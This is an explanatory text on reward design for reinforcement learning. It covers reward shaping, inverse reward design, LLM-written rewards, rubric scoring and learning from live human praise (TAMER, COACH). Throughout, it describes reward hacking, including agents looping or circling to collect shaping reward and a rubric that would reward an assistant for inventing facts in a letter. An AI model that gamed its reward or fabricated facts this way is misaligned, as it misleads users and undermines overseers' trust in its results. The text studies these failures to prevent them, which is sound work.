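The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and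 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy avoided hunger as effectively as the best policy for the exact reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. So 16 participants, or 53%, had written a reward that failed to express a goal they knew precisely.

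A rough calculation shows how this happens. One participant gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but rarely thirsty, so it earns almost 0.5 per step. An agent that does what the participant wanted earns 1 per step for about ten steps of eating, −0.05 per step walking to the water and 0.5 per step walking back. If the food is three steps from the water, this agent averages (10 − 0.15 + 1.5) / 16 ≈ 0.71 per step. At nine steps, the average falls to (10 − 0.45 + 4.5) / 28 ≈ 0.50, and it is lower still because the agent often gets thirsty again on the long walk back, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

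Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add the rewards up. Knox and Stone's trainers made the same mistake with live praise, but these participants had studied the algorithms.

Booth and colleagues also found that designers fit rewards too closely to one algorithm. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easier layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, or only four steps per episode, so some of these cases may be fairly minor. In a separate, more convincing experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings at discount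 factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of just 0.07. A designer who finds a good reward by trial and error may therefore have to start again after changing the discount factor.

The study covers one toy task, and an hour is short. Real designers have more time, but they also have to choose more than four numbers, and they seldom have an exact statement of the goal to check against.

### Extra reward for progress

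All but one of the 30 participants added rewards for intermediate steps such as drinking, although the task didn't require it. Researchers call this reward shaping. It is tempting because an agent rewarded only at the end may explore for a very long time before it receives any reward.

Shaping can easily change which behaviour is best. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (described in Klassen's 2016 presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

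The paper that Klassen was presenting, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), identifies which additions are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This addition leaves the best policy unchanged whatever potentials the designer chooses. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who wants to use another kind therefore needs to know something about the environment.

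Suppose the drinks robot can walk from the kitchen to the hall and on to the living-room doorway, and its designer adds 3 points for every step towards the user and nothing for steps away. The robot can then collect points forever by walking to the doorway and back. Each lap earns 6 points for the two steps forward and loses 4 for time, a net gain of 2.

Now let the potentials be 0 for the kitchen, 3 for the hall and 6 for the doorway, with γ = 0.9.

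| Move | Added reward | Weight from discounting | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hall | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 1 | 2.700 |
| Hall to doorway | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.160 |
| Doorway to hall | 0.9 × 3 − 6 = −3.3 | 0.81 | −2.673 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3.0 | 0.729 | −2.187 |
| Whole lap | | | 0 |

The robot still gets extra reward on the way to the doorway, but it loses it again on the way to the kitchen. The γ in the formula is essential. If the designer used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, the additions would total 3 + 2.7 − 2.43 − 2.187 ≈ 1.08 per lap, and with large enough potentials the robot would go back to pacing.

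The same cancellation happens on any route. Each step adds the discounted potential of the new state, and the next step subtracts it again, so in the long run only −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, remains. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy that starts there by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Klassen gives the equivalent result for single decisions. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, shaping turns it into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted term is the same for every action, so shaping does not change which action is best.

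*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when a task ends, the designer has to set the last state's potential to zero, because no later step subtracts it. Otherwise, without discounting, a robot that walked two steps to the doorway and switched itself off there would keep 6 points of shaping reward and score −2 + 6 = 4, as much as it gets for a careful delivery to the sofa.

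The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent then needs to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would not need to train the agent, but rough estimates can help. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent on a grid moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that theory explains much less about when shaping speeds up learning than about when it is safe.

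The theorem guarantees that adding potentials won't change the optimal behaviour, even if the designer's original reward is bad. Potentials can help a robot find the garden sooner, but if the original weights favour the charger, the robot will still end up at the charger.

### Comparing the reward with a user's ranking

A designer can check the reward itself before training by asking the user to rank some recorded trajectories and computing whether the returns give the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues turned this into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

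σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the user and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only for the user. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose the user ranks five of the robot's trips, which gives ten pairs. The designer forgot about spills, so the reward ranks a trip with a spill two places too high but orders the other trips correctly. Then 8 pairs agree and 2 disagree, and with no ties the score is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. If the reward instead gave the same return to that trip and the two it was wrongly ranked above, 7 pairs would agree and 3 would tie, and the score would be 7 / √(10 × 7) ≈ 0.84. Potential-based shaping does not change the score as long as the trajectories in each pair start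 from the same situation and the end of the task is handled as described above.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who each chose the better of two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty, both with and without the score. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. Their reported workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 without the score to 1.96 with it and 1.83 with the plot added. The "expert's preferences" were a ranking of 12 trajectories based on the task's own measure of success, so they had none of the inconsistency of a real person's ranking.

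In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task. They had to tune eight weights from scratch for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared pairs of video clips. All 11 practitioners saw 15 of these pairs and the return of every clip under their current weights, but only six also saw the score.

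| | With the score (6 people) | Without it (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad | 0.63 (standard error 0.18) | 0.20 (standard error 0.20) |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

People with the score also reported about 30% less workload.

These samples are very small. For five people with an average of 0.20, a standard error of 0.20 is about the maximum possible, and it implies that one person's reward led to a landing almost every time while the other four people's rewards almost never did. A second person with similar success would have doubled the group's average. The difference in landings had a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

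The two studies make it likely that the score helps, especially since the first compared each person with themselves, but they give only a poor estimate of how much. Even with the score, tuning eight weights took over 40 attempts, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues fitted the weights to the comparisons automatically.

A high score also covers only the trajectories that someone ranked. If none of the five trips went to the garden, the score could be a perfect 1 even though the robot learned to ignore people there. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories with clearly different behaviour, and they collected theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. This makes the score more likely to reveal a faulty reward, though a fully trained agent may still behave in a way that none of the ranked trajectories show.

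### Treating the written reward as evidence

No designer can think of every situation, so an agent might do better to consider what its designer had in mind when writing the reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. In their example, a designer expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and drives straight through it.

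Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and w* the weights that would express what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ(ξ)]).

Here ξ is a trajectory that the robot would follow in that environment if it trained on w̃, φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. Since the designer's environment had no lava, a weight of −100 on lava would have led to the same behaviour there as a weight of 0. The robot can therefore work out that the written reward gives no information about lava.

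Suppose the drinks robot's designer tested it only on wood and tiles, and the new house has a pale rug in front of the sofa. Crossing the rug saves two steps. The robot considers three values equally likely for crossing it: −10, 0 and +10. Taken literally, the written reward gives the rug a weight of 0, so crossing is better by 2. Averaging over the three values gives the same answer. But in the worst case, crossing loses 10 and gains 2, so a cautious robot walks around.

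Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this worst-case rule. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes variants that apply it to each state or to a whole trajectory. Every version needs a point of comparison to define "worst", because a reward has no natural zero. If that point is the starting position, a very unsure robot will stay where it is. In preliminary tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, comparing with typical behaviour in the designer's environment worked best.

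In the main experiments, on simulated maps with 5% lava, robots that used this method entered the lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava sensor and received each patch of ground only as 50 raw numbers. The method did worse when a classifier first labelled every patch as dirt, grass or target, since some lava then looked like the target.

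Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. They expect the robot will need to ask its designer about cases it is unsure of. The robot must also know which rewards the designer could have written, an assumption that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in one layout but failed in another. One weakness is that the formula treats a designer's mistakes as random, whereas most of the participants made the same mistake of ranking conditions by how good they seemed. An agent that knew about this habit could correct for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors to later work and used simulated designers in their experiments.

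### Goals in ordinary language

Few users will write reward weights, but anyone can tell a robot to "bring it quickly and don't wake the child". A language model can turn this request into a reward. Given the request and a written record or video of what the agent did, it returns a score, and the agent is then trained to behave in ways that score highly. If the video doesn't show the carpet behind the sofa, a robot that spills there will score as well as one that doesn't spill.

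*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) limits the effect of a vision language model's errors by using the model only to supply the potentials for shaping. By the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, these errors can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. The theorem also holds if the potentials change during training, so the model can keep improving them. The designer still has to provide a correct reward for finishing the task.

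Language models can also write the reward as a program, which has the advantage that a person can read it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 descriptions of several tasks and trained agents on the code it wrote. In one task, DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. In a second version of the procedure, the researchers ran a short trial of 500 episodes, used a program to look for warning signs such as a high reward with little success, and asked the model to revise its code up to three times.

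| Task | No added reward | First draft | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

First drafts of the reward were unreliable. On the large DoorKey grid, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points across ten runs, so most drafts worked either nearly always or hardly ever. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward. One DoorKey draft gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a lot of reward while reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. A hundred steps forward would earn 2 points, while this type of environment normally gives at most 1 for reaching the goal.

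Revision helped a great deal on the first two tasks, but Wang and colleagues' control experiments suggest that the diagnosis of each draft was only part of the reason. When the model received only the trial results and a request to improve its code, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a general list of common mistakes, without saying which of them the draft had made, raised this to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a further test, three language models received this list and a full description of the programming interface before writing their first drafts. Revision then had no statistically significant advantage in any of the six comparisons, after correction for the number of tests. Warning the model about known mistakes at the start therefore probably provides much of the benefit.

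The warning about high reward with little success depends on measuring success separately from reward, which these environments do. A robot that serves drinks in a living room has only its user to judge whether it succeeded.

An organisation may want to adjust a reward it already trusts. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) considers a health programme that decides which patients to call. When a manager asks for slightly more calls to one group, a language model turns the request into an extra reward for those patients and revises it after each round. In one illustrated round, coverage of the group rises from 22.0% to 27.5%, while the programme's original objective falls from 82.4 to 80.7. The method resembles shaping, except that the extra reward is meant to change the best policy. The manager does not have to choose a weight, but the language model's extra reward now sets the trade-off, so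 the manager should check both the group's coverage and the original objective before accepting it.

Users can also give corrections such as "softer" or "smaller steps". Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, trained a reward that takes the desired strength of each trait as an input. It learned the traits from about 200 labelled clips. Users could then get the behaviour they wanted with around ten corrections, while a method based on choosing between clips needed hundreds of answers. One of their examples is a household robot that should walk softly while people sleep. Users can only adjust traits the system has already learned, so a correction like "don't let the ice rattle" may have no effect.

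### Rubrics

For chat assistants, developers can break a description into a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it does not, a simple reward is

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Separate criteria are easier to check than overall quality, and they let a developer see where a response lost points. But they also give the assistant more specific things to exploit.

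Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord about broken heating, and the rubric gives 3 points for stating the dates when the heating failed, 3 for requesting a repair by a deadline, 2 for a polite tone and 2 for brevity. The user never mentioned any dates. A letter that leaves a blank for them scores 7/10, while one with invented dates scores 10/10, so training on this rubric would teach the assistant to make things up.

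The safer repair is to give a letter no points if it uses facts that the user didn't supply, much as Liu and colleagues rewarded short answers only when they were correct. The invented letter then scores 0 and the honest one 0.7. Adding a 3-point criterion for honesty instead would give both letters 10/13, since the invented one would lose 3 points for the new criterion but keep 3 for the dates. A larger weight would break the tie, but in a longer rubric the assistant might make up the loss elsewhere.

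The condition works only if the scorer applies it correctly. The scorer needs the user's request as well as the letter to distinguish real dates from invented ones. Even with both, it may accept a letter that begins "According to my records". Before training, a developer can write a few dishonest letters by hand and check that they score 0.

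## Teaching an agent with live praise and criticism

A user who cannot write a reward formula can still give what researchers call evaluative feedback, by watching the agent and pressing one key for "good" and another for "bad". Each keypress becomes a number, usually 1 or −1, and the designer has to decide what that number means. It could be a reward for the agent to accumulate, a label for the action it has just taken, or a comment on whether it is improving. This choice can determine whether the same keypresses produce a good agent or a useless one.

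### How TAMER learns from a keypress

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). TAMER fits a reward model R̂(s, a) to the trainer's feedback by repeating three steps.

The first step is to work out which action the trainer meant. People take a moment to react, and a fast agent has moved on by the time they press a key. TAMER therefore divides each signal among recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one. In mountain car, the car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose the drinks robot acts at the same rate and its user presses "good":

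| Time before the keypress | Action | Share of the praise |
|---|---|---|
| 450–600 ms | Slows down at the doorway | 0.375 |
| 300–450 ms | Turns towards the sofa | 0.375 |
| 150–300 ms | Moves forward | 0.25 |
| 0–150 ms | Raises the glass | 0 |

The latest action gets no praise because nobody reacts that quickly.

The second step is to update the model. If h is the signal and cᵢ is the share for action aᵢ in situation sᵢ, the prediction error is

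h − (c₁R̂(s₁, a₁) + … + cₙR̂(sₙ, aₙ)).

TAMER changes each prediction in proportion to this error and to the action's share. If every prediction starts at 0 and the step size is 0.2, a signal of 1 raises the prediction for slowing down by 0.2 × 1 × 0.375 = 0.075. Some praise goes to the wrong action, but these mistakes partly average out when actions occur in different orders. TAMER leaves the model unchanged when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may be looking away or may have finished.

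In the third step, the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. TAMER usually doesn't need to try random actions, because if the trainer keeps criticising one action, its predicted reward eventually falls below another action's, and the agent tries that one instead. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

TAMER ignores all future reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program that loses a game of chess has to work out which moves caused the loss. In TAMER, a human trainer who sees the robot turn towards the bathroom knows the sofa isn't there and can criticise the turn at once. The feedback already takes the action's consequences into account, so the agent doesn't need to add up the feedback it expects later.

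In Knox and Stone's tests of TAMER, human feedback helped agents learn quickly but did not make them especially good players. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and 19 trained agents on mountain car. At least a quarter of each group could not program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. The best method in their comparison eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing in its first 500. In mountain car, TAMER did better than a well-tuned conventional algorithm for the first five attempts and about as well afterwards.

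### Why accumulated praise leads to loops

Knox and Stone later reviewed earlier projects in which agents learned from human reward, and found that all of them discounted future rewards more steeply than usual. Designers who write their own rewards rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, but Cobot's was 0.7. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its value. The earlier researchers had apparently found settings that worked without identifying the positive circuits problem as the reason.

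Suppose a user wants the robot to go through a door, and gives 1 for each step towards it and 0 for each step back. When the robot is one square from the door, it can enter, which earns 1 and ends the task. It can also step back for 0, step forward for 1, and repeat this forever. With discount factor γ, the return from looping is

0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.9, looping earns 0.9 / 0.19 ≈ 4.74, so the robot will never enter. Looping is better than entering whenever γ + γ² > 1, that is, for γ above about 0.62. A time limit doesn't solve the problem, because one lap followed by entering earns γ + γ². At the same discount factors, the robot would put off entering until its time had nearly run out.

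The user could offer a larger reward for entering, but it would have to exceed 4.74 at γ = 0.9 and nearly 50 at γ = 0.99. They could instead criticise each step back, which works if the criticism is stronger than γ + γ² − 1, or 0.71 at γ = 0.9. At higher discount factors, criticism has to be almost as strong as praise. A designer can use potential-based shaping to build this balance into a formula, but a user giving feedback with two keys has no reason to know that it matters.

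Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris and mountain car gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents never cleared ten lines in a game gave mostly praise.

Most of the reward models in Knox and Stone's grid experiment contained a positive circuit. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than any of the agents that did. One trainer reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

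### Letting the task start again

A discount factor of 0 removes the loops, but the reward model then records only what to do in each situation, and the trainer has to micromanage the agent. Knox and Stone found a way for the agent to look ahead safely in a small task. When the agent reaches the goal, it goes back to the start and counts the rewards from its next attempt as part of the same return, so reaching the goal doesn't stop it from earning more praise.

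In the door example, a robot that always moves forward now earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1 / (1 − γ).

| γ | Enter, and the task ends | Step back and forth forever | Enter, and start again each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.37 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.75 | 100 |

At γ = 1, looping and starting again both have infinite returns, so the robot has no reason to prefer either.

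To test this idea, Knox and Stone used VI-TAMER, an algorithm they had named in 2013 in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. VI-TAMER learns R̂ in the same way as TAMER, but combines it with a planning method called value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every square:

V(s) ← the highest value of R̂(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a,

where s′ is the square that action a leads to. VI-TAMER updated all 30 squares of the grid about 40 times between one action and the next, so the agent nearly always acted on the trainer's latest feedback. The method requires the agent to know where each action leads.

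After exclusions, 107 people trained agents on the restarting version of the grid. With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal five times within 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. Success did not differ significantly among the discount factors below 1, so giving future rewards more weight no longer hurt performance in that range.

Knox and Stone then tested the successful agents in unfamiliar situations, and those trained to look further ahead did better. They first started the agents from ten squares that were off the best route. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents reached the goal from all ten, and success was lower at lower discount factors. Then Knox and Stone blocked the best route. Nine of the 19 agents trained at 0.99 found another way to the goal, but only one of the 14 trained at 0.9 did, and none of those trained at lower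 discount factors. The far-sighted agents seem to have learned where the goal was, while the others had mostly learned a route. Some of the difference in the first test may have arisen because agents at different discount factors had explored different squares during training.

A real house has too many situations for an agent to update the values of them all between steps. Knox and Stone therefore tried a version that updated mainly the squares near the agent. It took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. All squares started with a value of 0, and because most feedback was praise, familiar squares soon had higher values than unvisited ones. The agent therefore stayed near the squares it knew, where it could not get the praise given at the goal.

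In a final experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. Without a pit, a trainer can avoid loops by criticising every action, because the agent will then hurry to finish. But if the pit also ends the task, an agent trained this way would go to the pit instead. VI-TAMER again did best when the task restarted. When the task ended at the goal or the pit, the version with mostly local updates did better than VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect this was because the local version was worse at finding loops.

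For current applications, they recommend agents that ignore future reward. They see more long-term promise in far-sighted agents and tasks that restart, but only once researchers solve the problem with local updates.

### Praise as a message

Loops would be less of a problem if people stopped praising an agent that exploited one. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people do stop, and compared two models of a learner.

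The reward-maximising learner treats feedback as ordinary reward. The action-signalling learner instead treats it as evidence about π*, the policy that the teacher has in mind:

P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × … × P(fₙ | sₙ, aₙ, π*).

Here fᵢ is the feedback on action aᵢ in situation sᵢ. Suppose the robot at the door initially assigns equal probabilities to stepping forward and stepping back being right, and that its user praises right actions 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time. After one "good" for stepping forward, the probability that forward is right is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. After a second, it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99. Further praise raises this probability, but it can't make a detour worthwhile, because the robot isn't designed to accumulate praise.

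Participants taught a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. The dog moved on a grid of nine tiles, and the correct route took four steps. Feedback ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, no response and praise in between.

| Experiment | People analysed | Learner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 dogs, each shown taking one step | 36 people created at least one loop |
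| 1b | 80 | The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 created a loop |
| 2a | 37 | One dog that steadily improved | A six-step loop still earned 0.67 on average at the end |
| 2b | 41 | The same, with seven perfect days | The loop earned 0.19, not clearly above zero |
| 3a–3c | 180 in each | Dogs or a child that learned from the feedback | People taught the whole task much more successfully to signalling learners |

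In experiment 1a, Ho and colleagues asked participants which sequences of feedback a dog would like. They used the answers to decide whether a longer route was a loop, instead of assuming that two praises outweigh two scoldings. This makes it harder to argue that people created loops only because they thought punishment was stronger than its numerical value.

The third set of experiments is the most relevant to designers, because the learners responded to the feedback. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward and two treated it as a signal. People taught all six to stay on the path, but the reward maximisers often kept collecting praise there instead of going into the house. Their teachers still gave at least as much praise for intermediate steps as the teachers of signalling learners did, and slightly more in some conditions of the dog experiments. Among the reward maximisers, those that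 could plan ahead, and so were better at maximising reward, were generally harder to teach.

Experiment 2b shows that people praise an agent less once it has behaved perfectly for a while. But a reward maximiser might find a loop before then and so never have seven perfect days.

The task somewhat favours this result, since Ho and colleagues designed it so that sensible signals would create loops. The dogs and children were also imaginary, and no one told the teachers how their learner interpreted feedback. The results are strong evidence against the idea that people naturally design incentives, but they don't establish that everyone labels actions as right or wrong. In experiment 1a, 16 of the 39 people gave praise whenever the dog stepped onto the path, even if it was going the wrong way. A robot that interpreted their praise as a label for correct moves would sometimes learn to go the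 wrong way.

Treating praise as information about an action, as a signalling learner does, is still the safer default for a designer. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, teachers who gave carefully designed incentives succeeded with both kinds of learner, while those who labelled actions succeeded mainly with signalling learners. A signalling learner can therefore serve both kinds of user. Bahrpeyma describes a 2013 method called Advise that uses feedback this way, as labels for the policy, and combines them with what the agent learns for itself.

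*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives another reason to prefer this approach. In its hypothetical example, a mentor praises a writer's short, clear sentences, and the writer keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading. Someone who wrote clearly only to earn praise would have no reason to continue. A household robot should likewise keep avoiding the rug after its user stops commenting on it.

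### Feedback that depends on recent behaviour

Whether people label an action "good" may depend on how the agent behaved before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told participants that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at reaching a goal without crossing some green squares. The dog behaved accordingly for two attempts. On the third, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. On average, people praised the first step of this route only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

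TAMER cannot represent feedback that changes as a trainer's standards rise, because its model predicts the same feedback for the same action in the same situation. A TAMER model that gives recent feedback more weight can adapt to the change, but only after its old predictions have become wrong.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

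A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing with the current policy, so the advantage measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. Take the drinks robot's hasty trip, worth 1, and its careful trip, worth 4, and add a fairly careful trip worth 3:

| The robot's usual trip | Value of usual behaviour | Feedback for a fairly careful trip | Feedback for a careful trip |
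|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 1 | +2 | +3 |
| Hasty or careful, equally often | 2.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Careful | 4 | −1 | 0 |

The user first praises the fairly careful trip and later criticizes it, as in the dog experiment. As the careful trip becomes the robot's habit, the user gradually stops praising it, which saves the user a lot of effort.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback f to change the policy directly:

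change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and α for the step size. Suppose the robot chooses between a hasty and a careful trip, and the probability of a careful one is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the probability is 0.5, and the gradient for a careful trip is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With α = 1, one "good" after a careful trip raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. One "bad" lowers the probability to 0.38, and silence leaves it at 0.5.

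Silence can be more harmful in some versions of TAMER. The original skips silent steps, but Knox and Stone's later grid agents updated their model at every step, so silence counted as feedback of 0. With these updates, if a user stops praising a learned behavior, its predicted reward can fall below that of another action. MacGlashan and colleagues report this kind of unlearning with TAMER in their robot study.

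COACH provably reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if feedback matches the advantage on average. Users cannot see the robot's policy, so they have to estimate it from what the robot does. The experiment shows that people's feedback changes in the right direction, but not that its size matches the advantage. People criticised the longer route more harshly after "alright" behaviour than after "good" behaviour, which suggests that the size doesn't match.

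On a real robot, COACH also has to handle delayed feedback. It applies each signal to the action from a fixed number of steps earlier, and uses an eligibility trace to give some of the credit to older actions. The trace is a running sum in which each action's weight shrinks by a factor λ at every step. MacGlashan and colleagues used this version to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They set the delay to six steps, or 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep learning, needed a delay of one step, which lasted just over a second. The right delay depends on the trainer and the task, so a designer has to measure it again for each new product.

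The trace can also bring back the loop at the door. When the robot steps back and then forward, the praise of 1 for the forward step also gives the step back a credit of λ. Praise on later loops adds λ³, λ⁵ and so on, for a total of λ / (1 − λ²), the same formula as before with λ in place of the discount factor. A long trace helps with delayed feedback but can reinforce the detours that come before praise.

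Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave suboptimally under each of three types of feedback: comments on whether an action fits the right policy, ordinary rewards, and advantages. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for each type. This matters because a designer seldom knows which type a new user will give.

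### When live feedback suits a task

Live feedback works best when the user can see each action and judge it within about a second, as with the robot's route across the living room. If the robot puts the milk on a warm shelf, the user will have nothing to criticise until the next morning, after praise for tidying up has already reinforced the action. Knox and Stone's 2009 paper left open the problem of behaviour that is hidden or has delayed results. The robot must also be able to make mistakes safely, because criticism comes only after the mistake.

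The teaching sessions in these studies were short. In the instructions on their *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone estimated ten minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training for Tetris. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further. A person might spend half an hour teaching a robot where to walk, but few would comment on every trip for a month. A designer can reduce the work by using a reward model that generalises between similar situations, and by asking for feedback mainly when the robot enters a new room or starts a new task.

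Users can also combine praise with corrections, such as pushing a robot's arm to where it should be. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot teaching, describes promising results from this combination. Some of these methods use the user's judgements to remove poor actions from the training data. This division of work seems sensible, since a robot can learn from "bad" that its grip was wrong, but not which way to move its fingers.

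Language agents are harder to teach from live feedback. Someone using a coding agent may ask for changes, review its edits and decide hours later whether to keep them, and usually doesn't rate the individual steps. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes feedback in such work as sparse, delayed and noisy. In its data, 96% of work segments had no outcome label. It therefore trains a critic, a model that scores the agent's work, using rubrics to get a training signal from the unlabelled segments too. The critic can choose the best of several attempts or stop a poor one early, so the user does not have to watch every step.

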